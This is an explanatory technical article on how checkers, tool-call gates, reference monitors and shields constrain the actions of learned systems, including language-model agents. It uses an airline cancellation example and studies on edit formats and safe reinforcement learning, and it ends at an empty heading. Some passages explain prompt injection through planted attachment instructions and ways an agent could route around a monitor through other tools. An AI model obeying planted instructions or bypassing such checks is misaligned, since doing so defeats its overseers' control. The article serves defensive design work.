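# Explicit interfaces that let external tools check the actions of a learned system

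## What an explicit interface is and what it lets others check

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of numbers called weights. Some learned systems steer vehicles or robots. Others are language-model agents, which take a request in ordinary language and carry it out by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for other software to do something, such as search a database, send a message or cancel a booking.

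People can try to verify that a learned system will stay within some limit by analysing its weights. Alternatively, they can make the system act only through an explicit interface, such as a fixed list of actions or a plan in a small language, and have a separate program, the checker, accept or reject each proposed action or plan. The checker can be a short piece of conventional code, which people have decades of practice in verifying.

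### Why the weights are hard to check

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the standard problem as showing that, for a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ, ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, a verification tool searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires, for example, that an image classifier give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one.

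Such proofs exist, but they take a lot of computation. For the most popular architectures and properties the problem is NP-complete, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. The same paper describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing system, gives a limit of 68 million nodes for one solver. The limit may be rising, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also note that many tools reason in exact arithmetic while networks run in rounded arithmetic, so whether a borderline counterexample is valid can depend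 on the software that executes the network.

Language models are even harder to check because their inputs are strings of text. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. They avoid this problem by translating the model into a simpler kind of machine that existing methods can analyse, but the translation only covers transformers with a single layer, and the language models in practical use have many.

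Deciding what to prove may be an even greater difficulty than size. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that it can be unclear what correctness means for a network, whereas one can at least require an ordinary program to terminate. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, mostly local robustness. A requirement such as "never cancel a booking that the customer is not entitled to cancel" is different because it is about bookings and entitlements, and the weights contain no labelled object of either kind for a verifier to refer to.

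### The system, the interface, the specification and the checker

An explicit interface can make it easier to prove that the actions a learned system takes in the world satisfy a property ψ. A checker C sits between the learned system f and the world. It passes an action only if the action satisfies ψ, and otherwise substitutes a default that also satisfies ψ (often, doing nothing). Then ψ(C(f(x))) holds for every input x, whatever f is. Somebody must still prove a statement about all inputs, but the statement is about C, so engineers can retrain or replace f without repeating the proof. However, ψ can mention only what C can read, and the argument doesn't show that f will do useful work.

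For example, an airline might let its customer-service agent cancel a booking only if no flight on it has been flown and the booking is less than 24 hours old. The learned system is the language model that talks to the customer. The interface is the set of tool calls the model can make, including one that cancels a booking by its number. The specification is the rule in a form that a program can evaluate: at time t, the agent may cancel booking b if no flight in b has the status "flown" and t − created(b) < 24 hours. The checker is a gate, a program that allows or blocks each proposed call before it runs.

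The call carries only a booking number, so the gate needs other data to check the two conditions. For the first, it has to read the flights on the booking and the current status of each from the airline's own records. For the second, it needs the time the booking was made and a clock that the agent cannot set. If the agent instead supplied the booking's age as an argument to the tool, the gate would compare the agent's claim with the limit, and a false claim would pass. A flight status fetched at the start of a long conversation may also be out of date by the end.

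The guarantee depends only on the other three parts. The gate will block a forbidden cancellation even if the learned system is confused or under an attacker's influence, though whether customers get any help still depends on the system.

The interface has to be the only way for the agent to produce the effect being checked. If the agent can also edit database records, or use a booking-change tool to remove every flight from a booking, it can cancel the booking without making a cancellation call. *Kairos* (2026) monitors all traffic between an isolated agent and the outside, on the grounds that monitors at the tool layer cover only the actions an agent declares. Every design of this kind misses effects that never appear at its interface.

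The specification has to state everything its writers meant. The airline's rule doesn't restrict who can cancel a booking, so a request to cancel a stranger's two-hour-old booking meets both conditions. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions with a partly verified checker, states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Vague words cause similar problems. The airline would have to decide, for instance, whether changing a flight restarts the 24 hours.

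The checker must apply the specification correctly and to correct data, and the agent must have no way to alter it. *Agenra* proves properties of the core of its checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but it still lists the compiler, the runtime, and the application's descriptions of its tools and data sources as things that must be trusted. A compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work for a guarantee to hold. For the airline, these include the gate, the booking records, the clock and the software that carries calls to the gate. The language model is not part of this set, and the purpose of the arrangement is to keep it out.

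### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers arrived at this arrangement in the early 1970s to control untrusted human users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson's panel was concerned about malicious users with legitimate access, who could write and run arbitrary programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. In table form, the list has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells.

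Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Under the second requirement, any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system therefore counted as part of the monitor, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Similarly, if an agent framework exempts its "internal" tools from the check, those tools must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

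Anderson also explained why attempted break-ins cannot replace such analysis. A team of testers can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown. The same reasoning applies to a language model that has withstood attempted attacks.

One of the study's practical conclusions is directly relevant to learned systems. The panel judged that no commercial system of the day could be certified for users who were free to program. But it thought a secure query system was feasible on the same equipment, provided that users had only the query system's own operations and that trustworthy people had built it. The hardware and the users were the same in both cases, and the difference was how much the interface let the users express. According to the study, the concept assumes that the computer knows who each user is, that the hardware works, and that somebody protects the building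 and the communication lines.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, includes similar requirements among its eight general design principles. Complete mediation requires a system to check the authority for every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request and treat remembered results of earlier checks with suspicion, because they can go stale like the airline's flight status. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This matters because ordinary use rarely exercises improper access paths, so only line-by-line inspection will find the errors that open them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

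### Histories, sources and false alarms

Many rules depend on what has happened so far as well as on the present call. A trace is the ordered record of a system's actions and the results it received. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows in a finite trace. "The agent never cancels a booking after one of its flights has been flown" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite step, which a gate can refuse. "Every entitled customer eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because a refund might still come after any finite trace without one. A gate cannot enforce this rule, since refusing actions will not produce a refund.

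A checker needs memory to enforce a rule that depends on what happened earlier. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor with an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The update function revises the state after each step of the agent. In the simplest case, the state is the set of tools that the agent may still use, and the update removes some of them once the agent has read something untrusted. For example, the airline's gate might suspend cancellations after the agent opens an attachment, until a staff member confirms.

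The attachment matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what an agent does by planting instructions in content it will read. *Agenra* assumes that such instructions can influence which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and in what order, and it aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. An attacker could still trigger calls that the rules permit. For example, instructions in an attachment might lead the agent to cancel a three-hour-old booking, which would satisfy both of the airline's conditions even though the customer never asked for it.

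Catching this requires tracking provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, and even that may not be enough. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) ran 50 attacks in which an argument had a trusted source but the user had not authorised its use. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through. Their own system, which also compares arguments with a statement of what the user asked for, let none through. A third check, modelled on an earlier design called CaMeL, also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks (32%). The test was small, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

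A false positive is a legitimate action or run that a checker rejects. Any safety claim needs to be reported with the false positive rate, because a checker that rejects everything satisfies every safety property. *Kairos* points out that a monitor can often only approximate provenance and that nobody can list in advance everything a user might intend, so a monitor that can only allow or block must err towards blocking legitimate actions or towards allowing attacks. The *Kairos* design therefore also lets the monitor hold an effect back and release it later.

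### Actions, plans and reasons

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, sets out the terms that research on language-model agents uses for this kind of checking. It treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and writes π ⊨ φ when the plan satisfies a property φ. Specification means deriving φ from what people want. Verification means deciding whether π ⊨ φ, and enforcement means responding when it does not hold, for example by blocking the action or substituting another. Many papers use "runtime monitoring" both for programs that only report a violation and for programs that intervene, but the review distinguishes the two. Its definition of "safety property" is looser than the one above and includes any formula of temporal logic (a notation for statements about order in time) that can be evaluated on a finite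 trace.

The review's main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating φ. In one study it cites, which used two fairly small open-weight models, enforcement stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Nobody has replicated those figures. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade of certainty to seven of the nine main claims they assess, including this one. A later repeat of their search also found ten eligible papers that the first had missed. The review is more reliable as an overview of the field than as a source of effect sizes.

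What a checker can establish depends a good deal on what the learned system exposes and when. If the system exposes single actions, the checker accepts or rejects each one as it is proposed. This suits agents that decide as they go, but the checker cannot check actions the agent has not yet proposed, so it may permit an action that leads to a state where every useful way to continue is forbidden. Shields, which filter the actions of learned controllers, use a model of the environment to check further ahead.

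A system can instead expose a whole plan, or a policy that fixes its response to every situation. Suppose the airline's agent must first write a short program that looks up the booking, cancels it if both conditions hold, and otherwise explains the refusal. A checker can then go through every branch before anything happens and confirm that the program cancels the booking only if both conditions hold. The check is useful only if the software then runs exactly that program. It also requires a complete plan in advance, which most deployed agents do not produce because they choose each step based on the result of the last. In 15 of the 38 studies in the review, checking happens before execution, in 8 during it, and in 6 afterwards. The other 9 do not define when it happens.

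Third, a system can expose its intermediate reasons. The agent might write "booked three hours ago, no flights flown" before it cancels, or a network might compute named concepts before making a prediction. A checker can confirm the agent's sentence against the airline's records, but this does not show that the cancellation depended on it. The model could have written the same sentence and cancelled because of something in an attachment.

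## How the form of an action decides what can be checked

An airline's agent could cancel a booking by calling a tool named cancel_booking with a booking number, or by writing a database command and passing it to a general tool that runs any command. Both may have the same effect, but the first is easier to check because the gate only has to read the tool's name and the booking number. To check the second, the gate has to work out from the command's text which records will change, and many different commands can change the same records.

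### Types, preconditions and postconditions

A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts and the type of each. Some types give a checker more information than others. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (Marron, 2026) compares a wait tool that takes its duration as a whole number with one that takes it in milliseconds. The two descriptions are almost the same length, but the first leaves the agent to guess the unit, and a checker that receives only a number can't detect a wrong guess.

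Types still leave a lot open. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, builds up the specification of a payment tool in four stages:

1. The tool takes an amount in US dollars, a payer and a payee. A payment of minus $50 or of $1 million fits this description.
2. The amount must be more than $0 and at most $100.
3. A limit set by the user replaces the fixed $100, and the specification lists the only resource the tool may touch, which is the payer's account.
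4. The amount may exceed the limit if a log of earlier events contains the user's approval of that amount to that payee. Only the runtime software can write to the log, so the agent cannot invent an approval.

Marron notes that even the last version allows double payment. One approval in the log satisfies the condition however many times the agent pays.

The conditions in stages 2 to 4 are preconditions, which must hold before a call runs, while a postcondition must hold afterwards. Computer scientists write {P} t {Q} to mean that if precondition P holds and operation t runs, postcondition Q should hold when t finishes. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract of this kind and keeps a table of trusted facts. It refuses a call if the table does not satisfy P, and adds the result to the table only if Q holds. However, the tool has already run by the time Q is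 checked. Discarding a bad search result does little harm, but discarding the result of a payment does not bring the money back, so for irreversible actions the protection has to be in P.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of candidates. At each step, constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the schema, so the output will be well formed.

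*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models, and with constraints it was 100% for every model. Some of the errors this fixed were real, such as a price written as text instead of a number. But when the task was to search the web and send an email, the smallest model only ever produced the search call, which the schema accepted because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, although the entire body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

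Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the same gap between valid and correct calls on a standard test of tool calling. Two models already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint did not change how often they chose the right function and arguments (about 55% of the time). For a third model, the constraint raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. All the models in both studies are small and date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models presumably choose better, but a schema will still accept their wrong choices.

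Constraints can also introduce errors. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if the schema requires one of ten tool names, the model cannot answer that none of them applies. In another of Verma's experiments, enforcing a format lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for one model and 25.3 for another. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for other software.

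### Silent failure

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studies what happens when an agent gets an action wrong and sorts the outcomes into three classes. In a success, the action has the intended effect. In a clean failure, the checker refuses the action or the action does nothing, and the agent learns of the failure and can try again. In a silent failure, the action has some other effect and nothing signals an error.

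Silent failures are hard to count because they may leave no symptom. For example, a test suite will miss a corrupted file if no test covers the corrupted part. Althoubi therefore defines the correct outcome before running anything. For a code edit, Althoubi writes the finished file first, derives the edit from it, applies the edit, and compares the result with the finished file. If the edit was applied without an error but the files differ, the failure was silent. For shell commands, Althoubi labels each command valid or invalid in advance.

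The shell benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from a collection that people maintain. The rest are altered versions, 1,986 for each of four errors: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. Options are settings written in a long form such as "--colour" or a short form such as "-n". The checker uses the shell's own parser to test the syntax, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the options with a list extracted from the tool's help text.

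| Checks applied | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, but admitting the most ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

A command is invalid if the shell cannot parse it or the program it calls does not exist. The syntax and program checks test exactly these conditions, so they raise no false alarms. They catch half the errors because two of the four equally large groups contain errors of these kinds, and that figure would change with the mix of errors. Their perfect score on those two groups is less impressive because Althoubi used the same two tests to label the commands. Both checks can make mistakes in practice, because the parser rejects incomplete fragments and the program check does not recognize shortcuts that a user has defined.

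The flag check is less exact because its list of flags is incomplete. The full checker rejected 198 valid commands, all because they used real flags it had failed to extract from the help text. Accepting one ambiguous kind of flag, a single dash followed by several letters, removed 30% of these false alarms, and the checker missed no additional errors. But the benchmark contained no invalid flags of that kind for it to miss.

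A 10.0% false-positive rate would matter more in practice than in this benchmark, where four commands in five are invalid. Suppose 50 of an agent's next 1,000 commands are invalid. The full checker would catch about 48 of them and reject about 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. Althoubi suggests blocking only commands that fail the syntax or program check, and issuing a warning for a suspicious flag.

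Althoubi tested only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the study does not show how many real errors the checker would catch. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) rested on a false assumption, usually that a file or software module existed. Their checker identifies the assumptions behind a call and checks them against the agent's workspace. On a separate set of 2,508 labelled actions, it caught 72.2% of the calls with false assumptions and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 others. A tool that examined only the submitted code caught 2.5%, because nearly all of these calls were well formed. Most would have produced an error message anyway, so the checker mainly saved effort. In 79 tasks where it intervened, the agent used 11.8% fewer tokens and solved 48 tasks, the same number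 as without it.

None of these checks considers whether a command should run. A command that deletes the wrong folder passes if the folder exists. (Tracing what a command does as it runs, which a later section covers, can reveal more.)

### One edit in two forms

Suppose a coding agent reads this function, which decides whether a customer may cancel, and wants to change the limit on line 3 from 48 hours to 24:

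```
1  def can_cancel(booking):
2      if booking.has_flown: return False
3      if booking.age_hours >= 48: return False
4      return True
```

It can write the edit as "replace line 3 with the following" or as "find the line containing 48 and replace it with the following", quoting the old line in full. Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a comment at the top of the file, and everything moves down by one. Line 3 is now the check for flown flights. The edit by line number produces this:

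```
1  # Cancellation rules
2  def can_cancel(booking):
3      if booking.age_hours >= 24: return False
4      if booking.age_hours >= 48: return False
5      return True
```

The program runs without an error and passes a test of the new 24-hour limit, but customers can now cancel a booking after they have flown. The edit that quotes the old line would have found it on line 4 and changed it correctly. If the colleague had instead changed 48 to 36, the quoted line would no longer have existed, and the editor would have reported a failure and left the file unchanged.

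Althoubi tested 640 edits in several forms on 224 Python files, shifting lines or changing the indentation after the agent "read" the file but before the edit arrived.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct, unchanged file | Correct, changed file | Silent failure, changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Most similar text (fuzzy matching) | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
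| Unified diff, which quotes surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

When the file had shifted by a single line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. A line number doesn't specify what text should be on the line, so the editor has nothing to compare. Even in an unchanged file, 12.7% of edits that named a function replaced the wrong one, because another function had the same name. Line numbers are safe if a file never changes, but the experiment does not show how often files change while an agent is working.

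The zeros in the table also depend on the editor refusing any edit whose quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the editor use the first match, silent failures rose to 2.0% for exact matching and 2.3% for matching that ignores spacing. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a higher rate for first-match editing, with 11 wrong edits out of 97, all because the quoted text occurred more than once. Fuzzy matching did much worse when one edit changed several places, failing silently on 39.3% of those edits, because each place had less text to identify it.

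Althoubi's own editor, Robust-Apply, accepts a fuzzy match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But on changed files, it applied only 51% of single-place edits correctly, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching.

Whether strict matching is worthwhile depends on what happens after an edit is refused. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead recommends trying progressively looser matches, because strict matching causes most agent errors in practice and the agent's intention is usually clear. Agents also don't always recover from a refused edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes one that failed 183 times to make replacements in the same file before it ran out of budget. Looser matching seems reasonable where good tests will catch a misplaced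 edit, but it is hard to justify without any such check.

Line numbers create less of a conflict, because models are also bad at writing them. In *To Diff or Not to Diff*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several edit formats. The model solved 14% to 38% of tasks with formats based on line numbers and 46% to 54% with formats based on quoted text.

All of Althoubi's results assume that the agent may make mistakes but does not try to get past the checker, and that the software faithfully carries out whatever the checker allows. For agents that do try to get past the checker, Althoubi recommends a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the system. The results also do not cover prompt injection, because an agent following planted instructions can write valid commands and accurately placed edits.

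### Designing tools for analysis

The Bosque project, which develops the programming language used in Marron's payment example, argued in 2025 that people should design tool interfaces for formal analysis from the start. It objected that existing frameworks, including the widely used Model Context Protocol, give agents unchecked access and offer only a statistical assurance of good behaviour. A JSON Schema, the usual way to describe a tool's arguments, can require an amount to be a number, but it cannot require that the user has already approved that amount. Bosque puts such conditions in the tool's definition as code, so that a checker can evaluate them when the agent makes a call and an analysis program can examine them beforehand. For example, if a script uses a language model to calculate half of a lunch bill and then pays that amount, the analysis can report before any payment is made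 that the amount might exceed the limit without approval.

This position rests mostly on argument so far. The project reports that Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, was roughly 20% more successful at writing code for the payment tool in Bosque than in TypeScript, a common language, but calls this rough experimentation.

In exchange, the agent can express less. Bosque has no loops and excludes features that make a program's behaviour hard to predict. Even so, Marron has to limit the length of strings and lists to make the analysis fully automatic, so the analysis proves only that no small input causes an error. It also works only on Bosque code, so tools in other languages have to rely on tests and on checks at the time of the call.

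Edit formats involve the same trade-off. *SWE-Tester* (2026) chose a format based on quoted text, which can express any edit, over formats that can only insert or replace whole functions, because programmers also need to change imports and global constants. Similarly, an airline that gives its agent only narrow tools will get requests that none of them can handle. The airline can write a new tool, with its own conditions, for each kind of request. A general tool for running database commands would take less work, but it would let the agent bypass the conditions on cancel_booking.

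## Shields that filter the actions of a learned controller

The checks described so far evaluate each tool call or command on its own. For a machine that moves, such a check can come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, while everything still looks normal, so a checker that blocks only the final metre of driving will not stop it from going over.

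A shield blocks any action after which a violation of the specification might become unavoidable. A program computes the shield in advance from the specification and a model of the environment. The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. A controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state) to collect more reward. The interface is a fixed list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. The shield's guarantee does not depend on the controller, so it already holds during training.

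### The specification and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their main example. It holds up to 100 litres, and each second a learned controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed while trying to save energy. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

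- X p means that p holds at the next step.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q holds at some point, and p holds until then.

With one step per second, the rules for the tank are:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))
G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))
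```

The third line requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. All four rules are safety properties. A shield of this kind cannot enforce F(level > 50), because that formula is not a safety property.

The model, which the paper calls an abstraction, is a simplified description of how the environment may behave. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, such as the water's temperature, but it must include every change in the level that can happen. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second with it closed.

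### The safety game

A program combines the rules and the model into a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller picks the valve's position, and the opponent picks any flow that the model allows. Each of the game's 602 states records the tank's level, the valve's position and how long the valve must stay there.

The shield needs to know the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. The standard method finds it by elimination:

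- W₀ contains every state that does not already break a rule.
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains each state in Wᵢ that has at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wᵢ.

The program repeats the second step until it finds no more states to remove. Suppose 1 litre is left and the valve must stay closed for another second. The litre may flow out and the controller cannot prevent it, so the program removes this state in the first round. In the next round, it removes a state with 2 litres left and two more seconds to wait, because that state can lead to the one just removed.

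The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in W. With 3 litres left and the valve open, the state itself is in W, because the controller can leave the valve open. Closing the valve could lead to 2 litres with two seconds to wait, so the shield blocks that action. Counting in whole litres, the worst cases near each limit are as follows:

| Action | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Allowed |
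|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve at 4 litres | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Close the valve at 3 litres | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Open the valve at 93 litres | 95 | 97 | 99 | Yes |
| Open the valve at 94 litres | 96 | 98 | 100 | No |

Closing the valve at 3 litres would do no harm if nobody used any water for the next three seconds. The shield blocks it anyway because the model includes the worst case. This over-approximation prevents the controller from taking some actions that would have turned out well.

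Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, a system with such a shield never breaks a rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

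A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. At 3 litres with the valve open, the list contains only "open". A post-posed shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so if the controller picks "closed", the valve stays open. A post-posed shield also works with a finished controller that was not designed for one. The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

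When a shield replaces "closed" with "open", the designer must decide what the controller should learn from the action it chose but that never ran. The designer can penalise the controller for choosing "closed" or credit "closed" with the reward that "open" earned. With the second option, the controller may learn that closing the valve at 3 litres is a good choice. Even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe choices, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

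In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with and without a shield. The shielded players did better during training in every case, but in most experiments their finished policies behaved less safely than those learned without a shield. A controller that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action gets little training signal to avoid it. Penalties for blocked actions did not solve the problem, so removing the shield after training would be a mistake.

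### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. A desktop computer took at most about 2 seconds to compute each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank described here.

In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. But in the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and was not penalised when the shield corrected its choice found the best path.

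A neural network also learned to drive a car around a block, with and without a shield. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Controllers for the water tank found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

The fourth setting was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the learner's score. The learner saw only the screen, but the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a real vehicle would have to measure them. The models of the two grid worlds were also exact, so these experiments provide little evidence about how a shield performs when its model or its measurements are wrong.

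### Random environments and online shields

Sometimes no action is completely safe. If a robot shares corridors with vehicles that move at random, the probability of a collision at some point in an unlimited future is often 1 whatever the robot does. A probabilistic shield therefore only looks k steps ahead. For each action a, it computes p(a), the lowest achievable probability of a violation within those steps if the robot starts with a. Könighofer and colleagues allow the action if

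δ · p(a) ≤ p*,

where p* is the risk of the safest available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 2%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%, and with δ = 1 it allows only the safest.

This rule never blocks the safest action, so the robot can always act. However, if the safest action has a risk of 30%, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows one with a risk of 60%. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a fixed limit on risk, with the safest action as a fallback when no action meets the limit. Under either rule, p(a) is computed as if the robot will make the safest choices from then on. The shield lets it make riskier ones, so the real risk can be higher than the computed risk.

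The work of computing all these risks in advance grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the states and actions. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing them during operation, so that the shield only has to analyse situations that are about to arise. For example, while a robot travels along a corridor, the shield analyses the options at the next junction, taking account of everywhere the other vehicles might have moved by then.

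The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction if the analysis is late. A short horizon can also let the robot enter a position from which every action is dangerous. The 2022 paper recommends looking ahead further than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but such a position could still lie just beyond the horizon.

### Using the shield only where it is needed

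A shield can add a lot of computing time even when it rarely intervenes. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural-network controllers on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, Particle World, the five best controllers had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. With a shield, there were no collisions and only 5% to 11% of the actions were changed, but an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

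The researchers first looked for where the network needs no shield. Their program divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe. A neural-network verifier then tries to prove that the network acts safely throughout each of these. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe. The shield runs only when the current input falls inside an unsafe region. In Particle World there were about 60,000 of these, which the program merged into fewer, larger ones to make this check fast.

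| Task (five networks each) | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, shield on only where needed | Share of steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31.1–40.0× | 13.1–21.5× | 28.6–44.5% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1.3–61.7% |

The times are multiples of the time without a shield, and they depend partly on the researchers' choice to give each shield 1,000 formulas to check. For each Particle World network, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way using only its own sensors, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time, so the guarantee for the second row of the table is only probabilistic.

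This approach gives up one advantage of an ordinary shield. The proofs are about one particular network, so engineers have to repeat them whenever they retrain it, and the neural-network verifier joins the trusted computing base. The network must also be of a type and size that the verifier can handle. (Replacing the network with a decision tree, which a later section covers, makes such proofs easier.)

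### Specifications that change during operation

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule for the shield to enforce. Computing a new shield for each new obstacle may take too long, and preparing one in advance for every combination of obstacles would require far too many shields. With 20 possible obstacles, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

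Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare one shield for each of the 20 obstacles and combine the relevant ones during operation. The combined shield starts with the actions that all of these shields allow. In some states, this could leave the robot with no permitted action, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore eliminates such states, and then any states from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding them, as in the water tank's game.

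The robot also has to be safe when it switches from one shield to the next. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues treat everything beyond the range of its sensors as an obstacle, so the current shield keeps the robot within that range. This shield stays in use until a new one that covers the robot's position is available.

In simulated navigation tests, the robot never violated a safety rule. Preparing the shields took minutes. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a slow robot but would be far too long for a car in traffic.

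### When the model is wrong

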